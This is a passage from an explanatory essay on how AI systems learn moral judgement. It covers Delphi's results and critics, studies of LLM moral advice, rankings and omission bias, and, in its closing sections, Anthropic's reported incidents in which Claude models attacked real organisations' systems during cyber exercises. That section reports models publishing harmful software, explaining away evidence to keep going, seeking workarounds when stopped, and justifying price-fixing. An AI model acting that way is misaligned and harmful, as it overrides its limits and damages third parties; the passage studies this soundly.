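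The type of example also mattered. A version trained only on bare actions, such as "speaking", scored 87.1%, while one trained on a seventh as many examples that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", scored 89.7%.

### Verdicts that change with the details

A list of approved and forbidden actions would be enough to judge "stealing" or "helping a friend". Delphi's best results are on actions whose moral character depends on the circumstances:

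| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child | It's wrong |

Adding up pleasant and unpleasant words would not easily produce this pattern, because pleasing a child is pleasant too. The verdicts seem to depend on how much good the action does and how much harm. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports another example, in which Delphi disapproved of ignoring a phone call from one's boss, including on workdays, but accepted doing so during a meeting.

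To test this more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi was 16.1 points more accurate than GPT-3 on these. Whenever the added context shifted people's verdicts, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by a matching amount. This resembles the paired tests used for the car wash question, in which a small change should reverse the answer. The main difference is that Delphi's makers wrote these situations, while the public later chose its own.

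### Errors and biases

Visitors to the website soon found absurd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking Delphi about Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Verdicts also depended on wording. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Other visitors easily got Delphi to approve of racism, sexism or genocide, and the site carried a disclaimer within days.

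Some of these errors resemble those of a model that weighs familiar phrases against each other. Jiang and colleagues mention the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The benefit is obviously trivial beside the harm, but the crowdworkers who wrote about bad roommates and late guests had no reason to say so. Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might justify but being in a hurry doesn't.

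To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong response to 1.3% of them, or about 105. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, and in many places poor people can't exercise their rights in practice. If so, disagreeing with those statements need not reflect prejudice. The remaining errors, mostly about homeless people and people from North Korea, are harder to excuse.

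Delphi also learned its morality from a particular population. Most of the crowdworkers were white, educated Americans in the older collections that recorded who they were. Delphi correctly labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Such errors are a reason not to use Delphi to judge people elsewhere, though they wouldn't count against a model of how children learn, since a child in Ohio doesn't learn Indian table manners either.

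### Is an average verdict a moral one?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the whole project, however accurate the model. They compare it to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. A moral question has no such answer to check against, they argue, and the majority may be wrong. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on typical verdicts there could learn it. Past majorities accepted slavery, and societies changed their minds through argument. A model that repeats current opinion can't take part in that process.

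They also think the Norm Bank mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi responded "you shouldn't" to both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, though the first is a religious rule and the second is medical advice. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by arguing that recent moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That defence is reasonable for manners but doesn't cover health advice.

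Delphi's makers answer the main objection by saying that the model is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what a certain group of people would say without endorsing those judgements. They trace the method to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgements of many cases. They add that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

Talat and colleagues answer that producing a moral verdict is always prescriptive, because "it's wrong" tells people what not to do. But Delphi can learn about disagreement that its displayed answer leaves out. Suppose 60 of 100 crowdworkers call an action okay and 40 call it wrong. The loss is lowest when the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which accurately describes the disagreement. Delphi displays only one answer, however, normally the more likely one, so users don't see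 that 40 crowdworkers disagreed. If the website had instead reported that about 60% of American crowdworkers would accept the action, users could hardly have mistaken this for a ruling.

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most moral sentences for a story-writing program, and others used it to steer an agent away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In these roles, its predictions work as standards, whatever its makers call them. The critics are right about these uses, but their objection doesn't affect Delphi's value as evidence about learning, because Mikhail's argument is also about how people come to make their judgements, not whether those judgements are correct.

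### Adding explicit principles

Rawls later argued that in a theory of ethics, principles and common judgements must correct each other. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of using principles to correct Delphi's judgements.

For Delphi+, the researchers collected about 78,000 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. They had crowdworkers correct the answers, then trained the model again. Errors on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The model still learned from examples, but researchers chose which ones to add.

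Delphi-Hybrid has explicit rules. They come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, whose ten principles include prohibitions on killing, causing pain and deceiving. The system judges an action in four steps:

1. It rephrases the description and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the rephrasings and the parts, along with verdicts from the rules.
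3. It marks each pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. It keeps the set of verdicts with the highest total score, and the majority in that set decides.

total score = weights of the verdicts kept + number of contradictions removed

Delphi's verdict on the whole action has a weight of 3, and each verdict on a part or from a rule has a weight of 1. The system adds the weights of the verdicts it keeps, plus 1 for each contradiction it removes, and chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose Delphi's verdict on an atrocity is positive, and four verdicts from rules and parts are negative and consistent with one another. Keeping all five scores 3 + 4 = 7, and dropping the four also scores 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the final verdict is negative. With only three opposing verdicts, the options would tie at 6.

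The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. That is a modest gain for so much hand-written structure. More importantly, people can see which rule produced a verdict and dispute it. This partly meets Talat and colleagues' demand for openness, though someone still has to choose the rules and their weights.

### What the examples taught

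Delphi shows that a general-purpose network can learn from examples how circumstances change everyday moral verdicts, including in combinations it has not encountered. For example, nobody had to write a rule for when saving a life justifies killing an animal. This is evidence that a learner needs neither explicit rules nor a built-in moral faculty to learn this much.

Delphi is much weaker evidence about children. A child who received ten moral verdicts a day would need about 466 years to collect 1.7 million. Collecting the 1,700 examples that brought Delphi to 86.9% would take less than six months, but the network had already been trained on more text than any child could read, much of it written by people praising and blaming one another. In Heyes's terms, Delphi learned everything *from* people, without ever seeing what happens when someone gets hurt. It supports the view that moral competence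 can pass from one mind to another through language, but it doesn't show how anyone could arrive at that competence without people who already have it.

Delphi also does not answer Mikhail's main example. The bear verdicts depend on the purpose of an action and on how much is at stake, but in each of them the killing is a means. Jiang and colleagues report no test in which the same harm is a means in one version and a side effect in the other. Even if Delphi passed such a test, it might have learned the answers from its pretraining text, because trolley problems are so widely discussed. A better experiment would use the ablation method that Warstadt and Bowman recommend for grammar. Researchers would remove every discussion of such cases from the pretraining text and the Norm Bank, train the model on what was left, and test it on new pairs that differ only in whether the harm was intended.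 If the model still distinguished them, at least one learner would have acquired the distinction from ordinary praise and blame, and step 4 of Mikhail's argument would be in doubt.

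## Moral judgement and conduct in general-purpose models

Delphi learned to judge actions from 1.7 million human verdicts. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini instead get most of their knowledge of right and wrong from predicting text and from post-training aimed at their behaviour in general. People still often prefer these models' moral advice to advice from other people, including a professional ethicist. Many of these models also work on tasks for hours with little supervision, so researchers can compare a model's moral judgements with its conduct.

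### Advice that people prefer

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate ten pairs of moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. A university student wrote one evaluation in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants generally rated GPT-4's more highly.

A philosopher is a more demanding comparison than students. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reports that 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, the researchers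 concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

Such ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice, and readers may be responding to fluent prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes that objection to the 2024 study. Researchers at the Wharton School reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they used 20 published questions and asked 18 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 members of the public which advice was more helpful. None of the groups could tell the AI's answers from Appiah's. Penn Today reports that the public preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, while the experts found neither source more useful.

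Style therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, though one example may not have removed every stylistic difference. Even if it had, the source of the advice would remain unclear, because a model trained on decades of advice columns could give good answers by adapting what columnists have already written.

### Three difficulties in testing for competence

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models are morally competent, that is, whether they give appropriate answers for the right reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of a university where one of them teaches, describes three difficulties:

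- *Telling reasoning from reproduction.* The standard moral test questions are in the training data, along with commentary on them, so testers need new cases, preferably ones where the familiar answer is wrong. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father also a half-brother. A model that had only learned to condemn incest might react to the odd family tree without asking whether anyone did wrong.
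- *Many considerations at once.* Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A test of robustness should therefore vary both kinds of detail.
- *Several moral standpoints in one model.* Norms differ between cultures and between professions, and the same model serves people from all of them. No clever question can settle which standard it should meet, so the roadmap suggests that countries may need to cooperate on tests for different cultures.

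In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of actions in 116 short scenes and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The study uses moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models ranked the kinds of offence much as people did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. For almost every company, the ratings of larger and more capable models were further from the public's.

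A fourth problem, which affects every kind of test, is that models' answers can depend on how a question is presented. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that the answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

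### Finding the features that matter

Whoever writes a moral dilemma has usually already picked out the facts that matter, so respondents don't have to find them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this skill separately. They asked models and people to identify the relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement, and say what else they would need to know.

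The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Six models and 22 people answered them, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. The researchers used these choices to score each model in log-odds relative to the human answers.

GPT-4o had the highest score for identifying relevant features, 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills. That is a respectable result against hand-picked human answers, but the models' advantages were modest and the scenarios may have been in their training data.

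For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Such a scenario might describe an office party at length and mention in passing that the colleague pouring the drinks will be driving everyone home. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

This suggests that earlier tests had overestimated the models by using tidy cases. But the new scenarios, unlike the earlier material, were also unfamiliar to the models, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the clutter and how much from the unfamiliarity. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

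### Are the models bad at moral reasoning, or the tests?

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a larger test that marks a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, experts in philosophy wrote a *rubric*, a list of points that a good analysis should include. Another model checks each answer against this list. The best models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points.

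Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair. (Lazar also worked on the sceptical study by Kilov and colleagues.) The philosophers were asked to list everything relevant, whereas the models were asked to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. The table shows the percentage of the human-written points that each model covered in 100 dilemmas, first in a rubric of its own and then in an ordinary answer.

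| Model | Its own rubric | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models also listed points that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made, even though they had chosen dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. About 44% of the items in the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that items should be general, and rewriting those items raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

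This is good evidence that low MoReBench scores were not due to ignorance of the relevant considerations, but the small models in the table are a reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at writing a rubric but 17 points worse at writing an answer. Either even a small model knows most of what bears on a dilemma, or a long list of standard concerns, such as who might be harmed and who consented, will match most of the human points for any dilemma. Comparing each model's rubric with the human points for a different dilemma would show how much of the score comes from such generic items.

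Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the relevant considerations from organising them into a sound analysis, and add that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many as possible. Their results are strongest for knowledge of the considerations. The results also don't address the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, because MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared and listing more considerations doesn't help in deciding what to ignore.

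### Do a model's choices fit any ranking?

Weighing considerations requires treating some as more serious than others. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. Their test does not assume which ranking is right. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should judge cruelty worse than disobedience. Choices with this property are *transitive*. If the model instead judges disobedience worse than cruelty, its choices form a cycle and no ranking can fit them.

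The researchers used seven kinds of wrong from moral foundations theory, with physical and emotional harm counted separately. They tested five models on every pair at six levels of severity, and presented each pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices in all. They read each model's preferences from the probabilities of its first token, and applied three standards:

- The option that the model favours in each pair, even slightly, fits a single ranking. This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
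- The model follows a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. This was true of 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- The probabilities fit a mixture of several rankings, as they might if the model represented several moral standpoints. This was true of 13 sets.

Wasson and colleagues regard this as partial and unstable structure, but the first figure is more impressive than it looks. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, so there are 2^21, or about two million, possible patterns of choice, and only 5,040 of them are transitive, meaning that they fit a ranking. A model choosing at random would produce a transitive set about once in 416 tries, so these choices were far from random.

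The results still depended on the order of the options, which should not matter. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the cycles of preferences that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad after the reversal. A preference for whichever option comes first could even produce a transitive ranking by itself. If the order within each pair follows a fixed list, a model that always chooses the first option reproduces that list as its ranking, and reversing the pairs reverses the ranking.

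Averaging hid this inconsistency. Suppose a model picks cruelty as the worse of two wrongs with a probability of 0.9 when cruelty is listed first and 0.3 when it is listed second. The average of 0.6 looks like a mild, steady preference, which the model never showed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much like most people's. None of these average rankings matched any single set from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok.

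People's moral judgements have passed similar tests of transitivity, though the order of options affects people too. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their choices more stable, so it is too early to conclude that current models can't rank moral values. The result still undermines studies that report a model's "values" from averages alone.

Stable choices would not be enough either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue well about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model argued each case several times and judged which of its arguments were better. After training, reversing the options changed its verdict on difficult cases 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and its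 accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The reward used in training had made it sound decisive, and more of its sentences contained "must" and "should".

### A preference for doing nothing

Some errors have a consistent direction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater benefit, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action.

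A second experiment, with 490 people, found the same omission bias in the models. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose someone knows that a friend is cheating on an exam. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?", although the person has to do one or the other. People didn't show this bias, so the models can't have learned it simply by matching human verdicts.

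The final version of the study, published in 2025, also compared models with and without fine-tuning for use as chatbots. It traced the biases mainly to the fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that developers reward models for caution. If fine-tuning did cause the biases, the models' judgements were closer to people's after pretraining on human text, and later training distorted them. This fits the drift that Kirgis found in more capable models, although Kirgis could not determine which stage of training caused it.

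### Moral distinctions that no one labelled

Inspecting a model right after pretraining shows more directly what that stage contributes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven are base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and the other seven are their instruction-trained versions.

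The researchers gave each model short scenes of wrongdoing and recorded its internal activity at the last token, as a long list of numbers. For each moral foundation they then calculated a direction:

care direction = average activity for care scenes − average activity for other scenes

The other scenes showed violations of the remaining foundations or of social conventions. Multiplying each number in the direction by the matching number in the activity that a new text produces, then adding the results, gives a score for how strongly the text registers as a matter of care.

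Yu and colleagues also applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, to check that they were not specific to these scenes. The model received only the post, and its scores separated the posts in line with the human labels. This pattern was already present in base models, and training to follow instructions changed parts of it. Adding one of the directions to a model's activity while it was answering also shifted its moral judgements in the expected way.

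The researchers used labels to find these directions, but the base models had formed them by predicting text, without needing labelled scenes. This is stronger evidence than Delphi's scores that a learner can acquire moral categories without being taught them. Moral foundations theory links each foundation to a problem that human ancestors faced, yet the models learned to distinguish the foundations without that ancestry. People may still be born prepared to care about these things, but the models show that human language contains enough information for a learner to tell the foundations apart.

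Posts about disloyalty and posts about impurity also differ in subject matter, so part of a direction may represent topics rather than moral concerns. And the study tested only broad categories, not the finer distinctions that Mikhail's argument was about, such as whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

### When models acted on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to get into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and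 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous and found two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

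Anthropic investigated by restarting the recorded runs at various points, changing something and watching what the model did next. The table covers the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | What it took its target to be | What reduced or stopped the attacks in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | An explicit statement that the target was on the real internet |
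| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A sentence in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

These incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found no others as serious. It also found no sign that the models had hidden what they did or had goals of their own. But the company was assessing its own products and relied heavily on other models to classify what Claude wrote. It has given the research organisation METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

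### Moral knowledge, common sense or the pull of the task?

Ignorance of right and wrong is the least likely explanation. Before publishing the software, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so in the real repository would be an unacceptable attack on real people's systems. It then decided that the repository was probably simulated. When Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had likewise justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had called unethical.

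The models might instead have lacked the common sense to recognise that they were on real systems. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. So it could recognise the signs but rarely did so while working, much as models that know a car wash needs a car still recommend walking to it.

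However, that comparison exaggerates the bias. The working model had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions falsely said that it had no internet access. A sensible person told the same thing would also have discounted the first few odd signs. Discounting such signs for more than a thousand steps is harder to excuse, as is treating the security companies that installed the software as part of the exercise.

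The model's behaviour once it had doubts is better evidence. In reruns, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still continued in about 45% of reruns, as often as before. If a mistake about its surroundings had been the whole problem, correcting it should have changed the model's behaviour. The model stopped using the original route only when told bluntly that the target was live, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

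The models seem to have been strongly inclined to continue the task. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. The research model's original target had shut down partway through the exercise, so it could not complete its task. When the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of discovering the shutdown. Without that option, showing it only clear evidence that the internet was real kept it from attacking targets there, but it always looked for others that might be simulated.

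These results suggest that the main fault was a drive to finish the task, and that this drive largely caused the poor judgement about the surroundings. People reason similarly when they want a particular answer. One can't tell from the records whether Claude wanted anything, and Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak signs that the models doubted what they were writing. The reruns support the explanation, but they measure what changed the models' actions, so they don't settle whether Claude wanted anything.

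Reward during training may have created this drive, because reinforcement learning makes whatever leads to a completed task more likely, but this is less certain. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of that training. If the rewards were teaching it directly, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not, and the company found no single cause. Adding more training scenarios about good conduct reduced biased reasoning, so later training can at least weaken the habit.

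In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped if they had been wrong.
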